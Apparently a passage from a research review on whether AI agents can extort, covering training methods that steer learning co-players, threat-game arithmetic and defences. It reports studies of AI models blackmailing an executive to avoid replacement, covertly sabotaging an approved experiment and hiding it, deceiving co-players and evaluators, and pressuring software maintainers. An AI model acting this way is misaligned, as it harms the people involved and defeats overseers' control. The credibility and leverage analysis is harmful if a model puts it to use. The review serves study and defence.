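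The models pick each letter at random according to their output probabilities, and training adjusts these probabilities directly. So a shaper can learn to cooperate 60% of the time after a given outcome, which models cannot do reliably when prompted to.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the extra information alone was enough by giving one of two naive learners the outcome counts from the current episode but keeping its ordinary training. Both learners still ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. According to a third-party summary of the conference paper, shaping failed without the counts from earlier episodes, and it worked with a second small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

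### What the shaper achieved

The table gives average payoffs per round after training, when each trained pair played 100 games of 20 rounds.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Matching pennies** | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| **Stag hunt** | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
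| **Prisoner's dilemma, bonus for the shaper** | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The prisoner's dilemma in these experiments has T = 4 instead of the conventional 5, with R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 as before. The lower T reduces the most that strict extortion can earn. If the shaper defects in a share d of the rounds against a constant cooperator, it averages 3 + d and the cooperator averages 3 − 3d. The cooperator earns more than the 1 point from mutual defection only if d is below two-thirds, so strict extortion must earn the shaper less than 3.67 per round. With χ = 3, the shaper would defect in 40% of the rounds and average 3.40 to the cooperator's 1.80.

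The shaper's 3.96 is above this ceiling, as Garcia Segura and colleagues point out. A player would get about that much by defecting in 96% of the rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The opponent averaged 0.10 points per round but could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting, so cooperation was not its best reply.

In a variation that presented the payoffs as a table, the shaper averaged 3.50 and its opponent 0.53. A shaper can score 3.50 under strict extortion, so its payoff alone could have been misleading, but the opponent's payoff shows that this was exploitation too.

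### Why the opponent kept cooperating

The learner probably kept cooperating because it had stopped trying anything else. Each of its updates used 100 decisions (20 rounds in five games). A learner that cooperates 99% of the time defects about once in 100 decisions, so it gets very little evidence that defecting would earn a higher reward. Slow updating does not explain the cooperation, because in the main prisoner's dilemma experiment the learner's learning rate was ten times the shaper's and it updated five times as often.

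Another experiment supports this explanation. When Garcia Segura and colleagues listed the two actions in reverse order, both models began by cooperating in almost every round, and in some runs their policies did not change. Shaping worked after the researchers added a temporary training reward for varying the moves.

The shaper may still have used extortion during training. It first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the opponent continued to cooperate, and finally reduced it to almost nothing. It kept cooperating for longer against opponents that were initially less cooperative, which would make sense if it first had to make cooperation worthwhile for them. Applying the slope test to copies of the shaper saved during the steady phase, rather than to the final policies, would show whether it was extorting then.

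### The other games

In matching pennies, the opponent could have guaranteed itself an average score of zero by choosing at random, but it became predictable and the shaper won almost every round. Garcia Segura and colleagues had reduced the learning rate for this game to a tenth of its usual value because two naive learners settled into predictable play even against each other. The near-perfect score therefore reflects the weakness of these learners as much as the shaper's skill.

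The result in chicken is closer to strict extortion. Both drivers get 2 if they swerve and −5 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. When the shaper always goes straight, the opponent's best reply is to swerve. Measured from the crash payoff, the shaper then gains 8 and the opponent gains 6, a ratio of 1.33 that the opponent can't change. But the shaper only has to commit to going straight to get this result. Two naive learners also ended up with one going straight and the other swerving, and they averaged 2.00 each because either could be the one who went straight.

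Shaping added control over who won. A naive learner with the extra outcome counts also beat its opponent, by an average of 2.60 to 1.38, but this advantage came from the players' initial tendencies. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the letters that stood for the opponent's actions, the opponent started out more aggressive, and the naive learner lost every time, by 1.00 to 3.00. A shaper trained against the relabelled opponent won by 2.99 to 1.01.

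In the stag hunt, the shaper earned most when both players cooperated, and it brought about mutual cooperation in every run. Without a shaper, players settled on the safe but less rewarding option in nine in ten runs. In the altered prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation was worth 6 points to the shaper and the usual 3 to its opponent. The opponent earned nearly 3, so the shaper's 5.88 did not come at the opponent's expense.

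Rewarding the shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs worked less well. The shaper then did best by cooperating whatever the opponent did, so the opponent could defect without being punished. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that in the resulting equilibrium, the shaper cooperated and the opponent defected.

### Ordinary training produces greed

ShapeLLM is designed to make a model influence a learner. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) instead trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only to raise their own reward. They used self-play, in which one set of weights controls both players. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the conventional payoffs and the actions labelled A and B, every model at first earned more than the mutual-defection payoff, then drifted towards mutual defection during training.

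The same happened in two bargaining games. In one, the players divide hats, books and balls, and the trained models demanded as much as possible of every item, including those they valued less. In the other, Trust and Split, the players split coins. Each player gets a private rock-paper-scissors hand and sends one message, and then both submit a claim to the coins. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. In self-play, the models told each other the truth about their hands, but both then claimed all the coins.

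Trust and Split gives a player little reason to extort. The figures here assume that there are ten coins, as there appear to be, and that equal claims divide them equally. If the players always give all the coins to whoever values them more, each averages 50 points per round. If both always claim everything, each averages 27.5. A player that always claims everything against a truthful cooperator averages 52.5, and the cooperator averages 25. Strict extortion must leave the victim more than 27.5, so the extorter could gain at most about 2 points over the 50 from fair play.

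Piche and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to play Trust and Split against GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model that they left untrained and ran at its low reasoning setting. After about 150 training steps, Qwen began to take a growing share of the reward at GPT-5-nano's expense. In some conversations, it claimed that scissors beats rock, asked for the larger share on that basis, and got it. This is deception, which works because the victim is mistaken about its position in the current round, whereas a victim of extortion can understand the situation perfectly and still do best by giving in.

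### Training a model to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment to get cooperation without this weakness. A move's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if its advantage for the player was positive. Advantage Alignment adds a term that multiplies the move's advantage for the opponent by the sum of the player's advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting more.

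If the earlier rounds went better than expected, that sum is positive, and training reinforces moves that help the opponent. If they went worse, training reinforces moves that hurt the opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting models played tit-for-tat. They cooperated with cooperators and with copies of themselves, and lost only the first round to an opponent that always defected.

The table compares three training objectives in Trust and Split.

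| Training objective | Against a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Own reward** | Low rewards for both | Low rewards for both |
| **Sum of both rewards** | Highest possible rewards | Exploited |
| **Advantage Alignment** | High rewards for both | Almost always defects |

Training for the common good alone thus produced models that were easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues tested the Advantage Alignment model for weaknesses by freezing it and training a new opponent to earn as much as possible against it. The opponent learned to cooperate and gained no advantage.

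Like extortion, this makes cooperation the other player's best reply, but on fair terms. Self-play may help explain why training produced the fair version. A model that learned to extort would be playing against itself, and two extorters end up in mutual defection.

### Giving credit for changing a learner

Meulemans and colleagues found that M-FOS's training rule gave too much weight to the current episode, and they developed COALA-PG to correct this. Suppose a naive learner updates its policy on the results of 100 parallel games. If the shaper gains 1 extra point by defecting in one of them, its average across the games rises by 0.01. A rule that counts the point in full gives it 100 times too much weight, so the shaper learns to defect for the point and ignore how defecting affects the learner.

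COALA-PG divides the reward from the current episode by the number of parallel games and averages later rewards over all of them. It doesn't need access to the co-player's weights or learning rule. ShapeLLM's learner updates on five parallel games, so if the shaper's own training treats each game separately, it would give immediate gains about five times too much weight. This might be one reason the shaper defected almost all the time by the end, although the experiments don't test this.

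Meulemans and colleagues also tried their rule in a two-player version of Cleanup. Each player can clean the river, harvest apples, or "zap" the other player to freeze it for a while. Agents trained with the rule got naive learners to zap them less and do most of the cleaning. The naive learners still earned more against these agents than against agents trained with other methods.

An outcome in which the victim does more of the work but still benefits is closer to strict extortion than ShapeLLM's outcome in the prisoner's dilemma. But Meulemans and colleagues compared the learners' rewards with what the learners earned against other trained agents. To establish extortion, they would also need to know what a learner would have earned by refusing to clean. The agents were recurrent networks trained from scratch for these games, not language models with prior knowledge of bargaining.

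### Learning within a single game

ShapeLLM's opponent changes only when training updates its weights. A deployed language model usually has fixed weights, but it can still adapt to what it reads during a game. The results of Weis and colleagues suggest that this adaptation is enough to make a model open to extortion, and that a model can learn to extort in the same way. If a model shifts to the best reply within a game, a co-player can steer it by choosing which strategy to show it. As described earlier, a second model trained against such a victim learned to extort it, because it earned more when it steered the victim well. Once trained, it could extort without changing its weights during play.

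Weis and colleagues used two training methods. In the first, which they developed, the model learns to predict upcoming moves and payoffs. Before each move, it simulates the next 15 rounds for each option and leans towards the one with the better result. The simulations include the co-player's likely reactions, so a move that loses points now can still have the better result if it makes the co-player more cooperative within those rounds. The second method was standard reinforcement learning without simulation.

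The payoffs were T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, so a strict extorter must average less than 1.5. The model that used simulation averaged about 0.9 against its frozen victim, and the one trained by the standard method averaged about 1.25. Both scores are possible under strict extortion, but Weis and colleagues consider only the lower-scoring policy a fairly regular form of extortion. They suspect the other model found a more complicated way to exploit its particular victim. The standard method was also less stable. When two of its extorters trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

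At least early in training, models trained against a mixture of learners and memory-one players began their games by trying to extort. If the opponent turned out to be a memory-one player that didn't reciprocate, they mostly defected from then on. They therefore chose between extortion and plain exploitation based on how the opponent responded, which zero-shot extortion would also require.

The evidence that an agent can be extorted is stronger than the evidence that it can extort others without training. Learning only to find the best reply was enough to make the victim extortable. The extorter learned its policy through weight updates over many games, with the simulation method adding 20,000 games in each of 30 training phases. To extort zero-shot, a language model would have to get the same ability from its general training. It would need to predict how its co-player will adapt and choose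 moves that influence that adaptation.

Current language models may also be harder to extort than these small networks. Weis and colleagues note that large models learn in context and train on diverse data, but this doesn't guarantee that they look for the best reply in a game. Other researchers measured the policies of prompted models and found mostly fixed forms of retaliation and forgiveness. A model that plays grim trigger can't be steered into unfair cooperation. GPT-5-nano saw the hands and claims from each completed round of Trust and Split but still lost ground to the trained Qwen model. This shows that it failed to protect itself, but not that it adapted in the way an extorter needs.

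A direct test would be to have a known extorter play at least 100 rounds against an untrained language model that sees the full history. If the model cooperated more as the game went on while the extorter kept the larger share of the payoff, the model could be extorted through in-context learning alone.

### Does the skill carry over?

Without further training, ShapeLLM's shapers handled only one change, a longer game. In the prisoner's dilemma, shapers trained on 20-round games averaged 3.97 in games of 50 or 100 rounds, while their opponents averaged 0.09. But these were the same opponents they had trained with, and the opponents' policies no longer changed.

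Garcia Segura and colleagues also varied the opponent's starting policy, so that it initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shapers averaged at least 3.95 in every case. However, the researchers trained a new shaper for each opponent, each game and each version of the prompt, often with different training settings. The results therefore show that the method works in varied conditions, but not that any one shaper does.

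These shapers may also be unable to handle a new opponent. According to the paper, both models started from their initial policies only once, so the opponent appears to have kept what it learned from one trial to the next. The shaper could therefore finish training with a policy suited to an opponent that had already learned to cooperate. If it then played a new learner and defected 96% of the time from the start, the learner would soon defect too. M-FOS, the method of Lu and colleagues, had to shape a new learner from the beginning in every meta-episode, so its policy had to include the steps that get a learner to cooperate.

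Garcia Segura and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only small models in games with two actions, and that the players could communicate only through their moves. Larger models might be better shapers, harder to shape, or both. If players could negotiate or announce their intentions, a shaper might not need hundreds of rounds to teach its opponent.

For reciprocity, there is at least some evidence that a trained strategy works against unfamiliar co-players. The Advantage Alignment models that Piche and colleagues trained in self-play held up against a new opponent trained to beat them and coped with messages that described the hands differently. But the researchers trained models separately for each game, so this doesn't show transfer between games either.

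Two studies suggest that broader strategic skills can transfer. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) trains models through self-play in one cooperative and one competitive word game, with a method that accounts for the other player's behaviour. It reports strong results in strategic scenarios outside the training data. *MARSHAL* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains models through self-play in strategic games and then uses them in systems of several cooperating models. Without further training, performance rose by up to 10% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and by 3.5% on average across all benchmarks.

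Neither result is about extortion. Better reasoning about other players could help a model extort, but could equally help it recognise extortion or find a fair agreement. Gains in mathematics are even less relevant to extortion, because a mathematics problem doesn't change in response to the solver.

A proper test of transfer would train a shaper against many learners in several versions of the prisoner's dilemma, starting each learner afresh, then freeze the shaper and apply the slope test in games with new payoffs and against new learners. Success would show that training can produce a general ability to extort, but not that ordinary language models have that ability, even though the test games and co-players would be new to the shaper.

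## Do language models make extorting threats in words?

Some language models have made extorting threats without being told to. In experiments published in 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, models from several companies blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace them. Newer models have mostly refused or hedged in reruns of that scenario. In other studies and incidents, models have deceived each other and pressured people, but this is extortion only if the model makes a conditional threat.

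### How a threat differs from an extorting strategy

An extorting strategy and a spoken threat both make the victim's payoff depend on whether the victim complies. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the co-player learns this over many rounds, but a spoken threat may come only once. The threatener therefore has to state the demand, and the victim has to decide whether to believe the threat before seeing any evidence.

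Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma and spoken threats also differ in whether the extorter loses by punishing or by rewarding. *Credible commitments* defines a threat as a pledge to make an opponent worse off for acting against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to benefit an opponent who complies. In the prisoner's dilemma, an extorter loses nothing in a round by punishing a defector, but gives up points whenever it rewards a cooperator. With most spoken threats, the extorter loses by punishing instead. A blackmailer, for example, loses nothing by keeping quiet as a reward, but gains nothing by carrying out the threat once the victim has refused.

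### A threat game with numbers

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob pays her $1,000.

| | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob pays** | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| **Bob refuses and Alice does nothing** | $10,000 | $10,000 |
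| **Bob refuses and Alice presses the button** | $9,500 | $0 |

If Bob refuses, Alice does better by doing nothing. If Bob knows that she cares only about money and will never meet him again, he can predict this and refuse. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, analysed a game with the same choices, in which the victim complies or resists and the threatener then accepts or punishes. He observed that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out usually leaves the threatener worse off, so the threatener's problem is to make the victim believe them.

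Bob doesn't have to be certain, though. By refusing, he risks $10,000 to save $1,000, so he should pay if he thinks Alice is more than 10% likely to press the button. If Alice has committed herself to pressing it whenever Bob refuses, she gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he doesn't, so the threat is profitable only if he is more than one-third likely to pay.

Alice could commit to her threat by connecting the button to a timer that stops only if Bob pays. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also mentions carrying out part of the threat to show that the rest is serious. Victims can commit themselves too, for example by announcing publicly that they never give in, which gives them more to lose if they do.

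*Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extorter with twenty targets who may want one of them to resist while the others watch. If Alice had a button for each of twenty Bobs, pressing one would cost her $500 and might persuade the other nineteen to pay a total of $19,000.

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* suggests that extortion works well only under three conditions:

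- The threatener could gain more than it could lose. For Alice, the ratio is 1,000 to 500, or 2.
- Giving in costs the victim less than the further loss if the threatener carries out the threat. For Bob, the ratio is 1,000 to 9,000, or about 0.11.
- The threat hurts the victim more than the threatener. Here the ratio is 10,000 to 500, or 20.

The first condition means a committed threat is worth making even if the victim gives in only half the time. The second means the victim should give in even if the threat is only 50% likely to be real. The third is more doubtful, and *Credible commitments* argues against it. Suppose meeting a demand would gain Alice $5,000 and cost Bob $100, and carrying out the threat would cost Bob $500 and Alice $1,000. Bob should still give in if he thinks the chance of punishment is above 20%, even though carrying out the threat would hurt Alice twice as much as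 him. An AI system that wants to avoid replacement could be in a position like Alice's if keeping it would be only a small burden on the victim.

It can also be reasonable to obey a threat that the blackmailer had no good reason to make. In a game from *Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma*, a victim who gives in loses 2 points and the blackmailer gains 1. If the blackmailer carries out the threat, each loses 10. The victim should give in if the blackmailer is more than 20% likely to carry out the threat, but a blackmailer who is committed to doing so gains on average only if victims give in more than 91% of the time.

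### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic first reported blackmail in a test of Claude Opus 4. Nolan (2025) describes the test in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals*. Researchers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to internal emails, from which it learned that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. They also encouraged the model to consider the long-term consequences of its responses. In most runs, Claude threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead.

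A larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in several scenarios. According to Nolan, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Because models from different companies behaved alike, the researchers concluded that no single company's training methods were the cause.

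These were extorting threats, with a demand and a conditional promise of harm. In *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*, a response counted only if Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged it to be attempted blackmail and an automated search confirmed the email address and found specific threatening words. The search could have missed covert threats, which *Is that a threat?* distinguishes from conditional and categorical ones. For example, a remark about how upset the executive's family would be might contain none of the listed words.

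The scores measured whether a model would make a threat, which is only the first move in the threat game. They did not measure whether the executive would have believed the threat or given in, or whether the model would have carried it out. Exposing the affair after the replacement had gone ahead would not have helped the model keep its position.

In a version of the experiment that examined whether Claude Opus 4 suspected a test, the model stated in 64.8% of runs that it was in an evaluation and in 21.4% that it was in real use. It blackmailed much more often when it said that the situation was real, which makes it harder to dismiss the blackmail as play-acting by a model that knew nobody would be hurt. But the researchers didn't control what the model believed in each run, so something else in its reasoning may have influenced both its belief and its decision to blackmail.

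### The forced choice

The main criticism of the experiments is that they left the models almost no alternative to extortion. In the scenario, the models learned that the company's decision-makers were unavailable and that writing to them would not change their minds. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that "we forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". They added that real deployments usually offer better alternatives, so a model might communicate differently or find another way.

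Critics also argue that such a contrived plot encourages a model to continue the story in the obvious way. The researchers reply that they wanted to find any situation in which models would blackmail someone without being told to misbehave, not to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. They add that safety training should prevent blackmail even when a model thinks the situation is fictional. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* also defends this kind of test.

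An informal rerun by one critic suggests that the details mattered a lot. The critic made the characters more professional and turned the replacement into an ordinary switch to another company's model for one product feature. Across three versions, one without the affair, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in one of 30 runs. It still resisted in about half the runs, for example by leaking the affair to other employees or inventing technical problems with the switch. Its behaviour changed sharply again when the critic removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals.

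Anthropic's later explanation partly matches the critics' view. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that Claude 4's safety training was mostly ordinary chat and did not prepare it to act as an agent with tools. They believe that in the blackmail scenario the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it had learned to expect AI characters to behave. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

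If this is right, the models may have taken the idea of blackmail from fiction instead of working out that a threat would succeed given the victim's incentives. They could still have understood those incentives, since a story about blackmail makes sense only if the victim has something to lose. The experiments don't show which of these happened.

### Reruns on newer models

According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's evaluation. How well a zero predicts a model's behavior elsewhere depends on how the model was trained. Kutasov and colleagues report that only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were trained on scenarios resembling the evaluation. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed, but in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models.

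Their training experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 show the same problem. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the model's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, one of them blackmail, only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also discussed its values reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. The training therefore changed the model's inclination beyond one recognised scenario, but a model that can explain why blackmail is wrong presumably still knows how it works.

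An independent rerun also found no clear blackmail. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which tests a prompting method for ethical reasoning, reused the executive-blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage. In the espionage scenario, models from several developers clearly refused to leak files. In the blackmail scenario, the answers included hedges, mostly with the new prompting method, because a length limit cut off some responses that were moving towards a refusal. The paper concludes that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios. The blackmail scenario may appear in newer models' training data, so their refusals are weak evidence of how they would respond to an unfamiliar opportunity.

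In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new kinds of failure in 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They chose to present four, none of which is an extorting threat: covert sabotage, helping with fraud, mislabelling transcripts and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

In the sabotage scenario, the model disagreed with an experiment that its team had approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it reasoned that if it openly cancelled the job, the team would notice and restart it, so it secretly replaced a file instead. This kind of sabotage depends on secrecy, so it can't work as a threat, which the victim has to know about. Lynch and colleagues also warn that they set out to find failures and adapted the scenarios to particular models,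 so their results don't show how common any behaviour is.

### Negotiation and games between models

Negotiation gives a model many chances to make threats, but most scoring systems don't count them. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), six agents negotiated over a building project such as an airport. Each agent had secret scores for the options on five issues and a minimum score it would accept. A deal normally needed the support of at least five parties, including the project's proposer and its funder.

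When all six GPT-4 agents were told to compromise, they reached a deal in 81% of games. The researchers then told one agent to maximise its own score while still aiming for agreement. The success rate fell to 57% when this greedy agent was a party that wanted restrictions on the project, and to 27% when it was the proposer. In some games that ended in a deal, the others gave the greedy agent more than they would have given a compromising one.

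Those concessions resemble extortion in that a party that accepts an unequal deal above its minimum does better than it would without a deal, just as the victim of an extorting strategy does better by cooperating. The proposer could also block any agreement, which gave its demands some force. But hard bargaining without threats can produce the same scores, and Abdelnabi and colleagues measured deals and scores, not threats.

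Another version told one agent to sabotage the negotiation by isolating another party. Deals then needed only the other five parties to agree, so the saboteur couldn't block a deal alone. The success rate was 63% when the saboteur chose its own target and 58% when the researchers chose one. In the second case, the target also scored lower in the final deals, especially when the saboteur's interests matched those of the proposer and the funder. The saboteur harmed the target by forming a coalition against it, but this is extortion only if the target could have avoided the harm by meeting a demand.

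In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) studied how language models respond to explicit threats. In their opening example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. They tested whether a model could treat threats against a surrogate goal, a harmless decoy, like threats against something its owner cares about. Their 101 scenarios supplied the threats, so the results don't show whether a model would make one.

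Pham (2025), in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, tested how four models treated other models, with and without an instruction to deceive. In one game, a restaurant consultant knew that a tourist wanted authentic food but could earn a 20% commission by recommending a commercialised restaurant. When the tourist fully trusted the consultant and both could see their earlier conversations, three of the four models recommended the commercialised restaurant in most trials without being told to deceive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 85% of trials.

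In the other game, a model could confess to an evaluator that it was misaligned or try to deceive the evaluator. All four models chose deception every time, even without an instruction to deceive. However, the prompt described them as misaligned and listed the rewards for each outcome. They almost never tried to disable the evaluator or corrupt the evaluation.

Neither game shows extortion, because both deceptions depend on the victim's ignorance. The games do show that some models will act against another party's interests when the prompt gives them only an incentive.

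### Agents that put pressure on people

Agents have also tried to change the decisions of real people. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published an article attacking him personally. They interpret this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. In their account, the agent attacked him without first making a conditional threat, which is closer to retaliation or pressure than to extortion. If the agent had offered to withdraw the article in return for accepting its code, it would have been making an extorting threat.

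The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an agent that used fake identities during a test to pressure a software maintainer into approving a change. The report describes no threat to harm the maintainer for refusing, so this was deception and pressure but not extortion. The institute says it does not know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

### A general ability or one staged opportunity?

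The 2025 experiments show that several models could produce an extorting threat zero-shot. The prompts did not tell them to blackmail anyone, so this is stronger evidence than a threat made after the instruction "extort the other player". But the scenario ruled out milder responses, and the emails supplied a secret, a person with something to lose and a deadline. The models had to put these together, which is much easier than finding leverage in an unfamiliar situation or working out how a learning co-player will respond over hundreds of rounds.

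The threats are also weak evidence about whether models can extort in the strict sense. A model could learn how blackmail works from stories and still fail to infer that occasional unprovoked defection can raise its score in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Pal and colleagues' results are consistent with this possibility, since none of the policies they measured was extortionate, even when the model was prompted to exploit the other player. But they mostly tested different models from the ones that made the threats, so the comparison is only suggestive.

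Varying the numbers in the threat game would be a better test of general ability. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000 instead of $500, a committed threat would be profitable on average only if Bob gave in more than 83% of the time. If she demanded $9,000 instead of $1,000, Bob should pay only if he thought the threat was more than 90% likely to be real. A model that could reason about extortion and was trying to profit from it would threaten less often in the first case and lower its demand in the second. It would also look for a way to make the threat believable, and reconsider if Bob could show that he never gives in. A model that made the same threat whatever the numbers would be repeating a familiar pattern. Testers could run the same comparison with business contracts, access to data or other kinds of leverage, always including an honest way for the model to achieve part of its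 goal.

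## What are the safety consequences, and what protects against extortion?

Extortion by AI agents could shift resources to whoever runs the stronger agent, and it destroys value whenever an agent carries out a threat. The evidence so far comes from laboratory games and staged scenarios. Several protections look promising, but the experiments described below mostly tested them against ordinary selfish players, not extorters.

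### Routes to harm

Co-players can steer an agent that keeps adapting to them. This danger has the most experimental support, because M-FOS, Shaper and ShapeLLM all led naive learners to accept much less than a fair share. Hammond, Chan and colleagues wrote in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (February 2025) that nobody had yet really transferred such methods to language-model agents. ShapeLLM has since done so, but only with small models in two-action games.

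An agent negotiating for someone might also use extortion without being asked. The blackmail experiments show that models can make threats nobody requested, but those models were trying to avoid replacement, not to get a better deal for a user. Hammond and colleagues describe a study by Rivera and colleagues in which language models controlled eight simulated nations. All five models escalated conflicts to some extent, even from neutral starting conditions. This was aggression without a demand, so the claim that an agent would extort on a user's behalf is still an inference.

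The case that many copies of one model pose a danger is theoretical. Developers can copy a trained model cheaply, so a single model may act for millions of people, and Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures among the resulting risks. Clifton's (2020) research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, includes a threat game that helps show why this matters. The threatener gains 5 points if the threat succeeds and loses 2 if it carries out the threat after a refusal.

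Suppose a threatener gains 5 points when a target gives in and loses 2 when the target refuses, and each target has a 20% chance of giving in. Threatening 100 unrelated targets then loses an average of 0.6 points per target. But if the targets are copies that all respond alike, the threatener can try one first and stop if it refuses, losing only 2 points. If it gives in, the threatener can collect 5 points from each of the 100. The expected gain from this strategy is 98.4 points. Real copies would respond less uniformly, because their prompts differ and their answers vary.

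Stronger systems might also have a lasting advantage over weaker ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that if defending against extortion requires a more sophisticated learning algorithm, the cost of computing could widen inequalities in access to AI. In experiments, M-FOS exploited every simpler learner it played against, and the Foundation suggests that an algorithm one level above M-FOS might exploit M-FOS itself. Such an advantage might not last outside a game, because victims could leave, copy the method or change the rules.

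Clifton is concerned that threats could lead to destruction as well as unfair shares. Carrying out a threat usually harms both sides, and the harm may grow as the actors become more powerful. Agents might also race to commit to threats before their rivals do. In Clifton's version of chicken, both players get 0 if neither commits to going straight, a lone committer gains 1 while the other loses 1, and both lose 10 if both commit. In the equilibrium where players choose at random, each commits 10% of the time. Both therefore commit in 1% of games, and each player averages −0.1, which is worse than the 0 they would get if neither could commit.

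### Would capable agents extort by default?

The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that capable agents might extort others, because they will probably consider how others learn, and an agent that cares only about its own reward can profit by extorting weaker learners. Citing Milinski, the Foundation notes that a significant minority of people play generously when everyone has equal incentives but switch to extortion when offered something extra, such as a job, whereas M-FOS extorted without any extra incentive.

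This argument applies best to agents trained to maximise a reward against weaker opponents. It applies less well to prompted language models, since none of the policies that Pal and colleagues measured was extortionate. A user can easily give a model a selfish aim by telling it to maximise its own score, but extortion also requires a plan for making the co-player's cooperation worthwhile, which those models did not show.

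Self-play, retaliation and reputation could all limit extortion. Two M-FOS players cooperate with each other, so the Cooperative AI Foundation puts the share at which M-FOS's extortion would level off at 0% and argues that a world of only such agents would be highly cooperative. Hammond and colleagues suggest that an agent facing a near-copy of itself might avoid aggression because it expects the copy to make the same choice. But both arguments concern equals, and neither effect would protect weaker learners.

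Retaliation helps only if victims are willing to accept a lower payoff to punish the extortioner, as some people are. Reputation helps only if other agents notice it and respond sensibly, which the language models in the reputation experiments described below did not do well.

### Detecting extortion in deployment

A tester can check for extortion by varying the co-player and measuring how the two players' payoffs move together. A deployed agent sees only its own interactions, so it has to vary its own behaviour to find out whether it is facing an extorter.

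If the agent cooperates for 20 rounds with the randomising χ = 3 extorter from the earlier worked example, there is about a 96% chance that the extorter defects at least once unprovoked. An unprovoked defection rules out tit-for-tat, but it could also come from a player that defects at random. The agent can tell these two apart by defecting for the next 20 rounds, because the extorter soon stops cooperating altogether, whereas a random player continues as before.

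With this refusal, the agent would score about 18 points less than if it gave in throughout, including the rounds it takes to restore cooperation afterwards. That is roughly what it would score in nine rounds of giving in. The agent should therefore refuse only after seeing repeated unprovoked defections, or it will damage its relationship with a fair partner.

Forty rounds can reveal the pattern but not the extortion factor, which takes thousands of rounds to estimate. Combining reports from several victims could help. The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes that agents report exploitative behaviour to a trusted enforcement agency. An agency with records from 100 victims, each covering 20 rounds, would have 2,000 rounds to examine. It would have to allow for opening moves, which distort the results of short games, and for the possibility that an extorter treats some victims differently from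 others.

Outside simple games, the agent may not know the other side's payoffs or which actions count as defection. Spoken threats are easier to recognise because they include a demand, but the victim still has to judge whether the threatened act matters. In preliminary experiments, Oesterheld and colleagues found that some models seemed never to give in to threats. Others, including strong models, often gave in as readily to pointless threats (for example, to spend $100 on baking pizzas unless the user ends an advertising campaign) as to harmful ones.

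### Refusing or leaving

Refusal works best if the threatener expects it and so makes no threat. If the threatener has already committed to carrying out the threat, refusing leads to the worst outcome for both. Hammond and colleagues point out that an agent can use the same ability to make commitments both to threaten others and to resist their threats.

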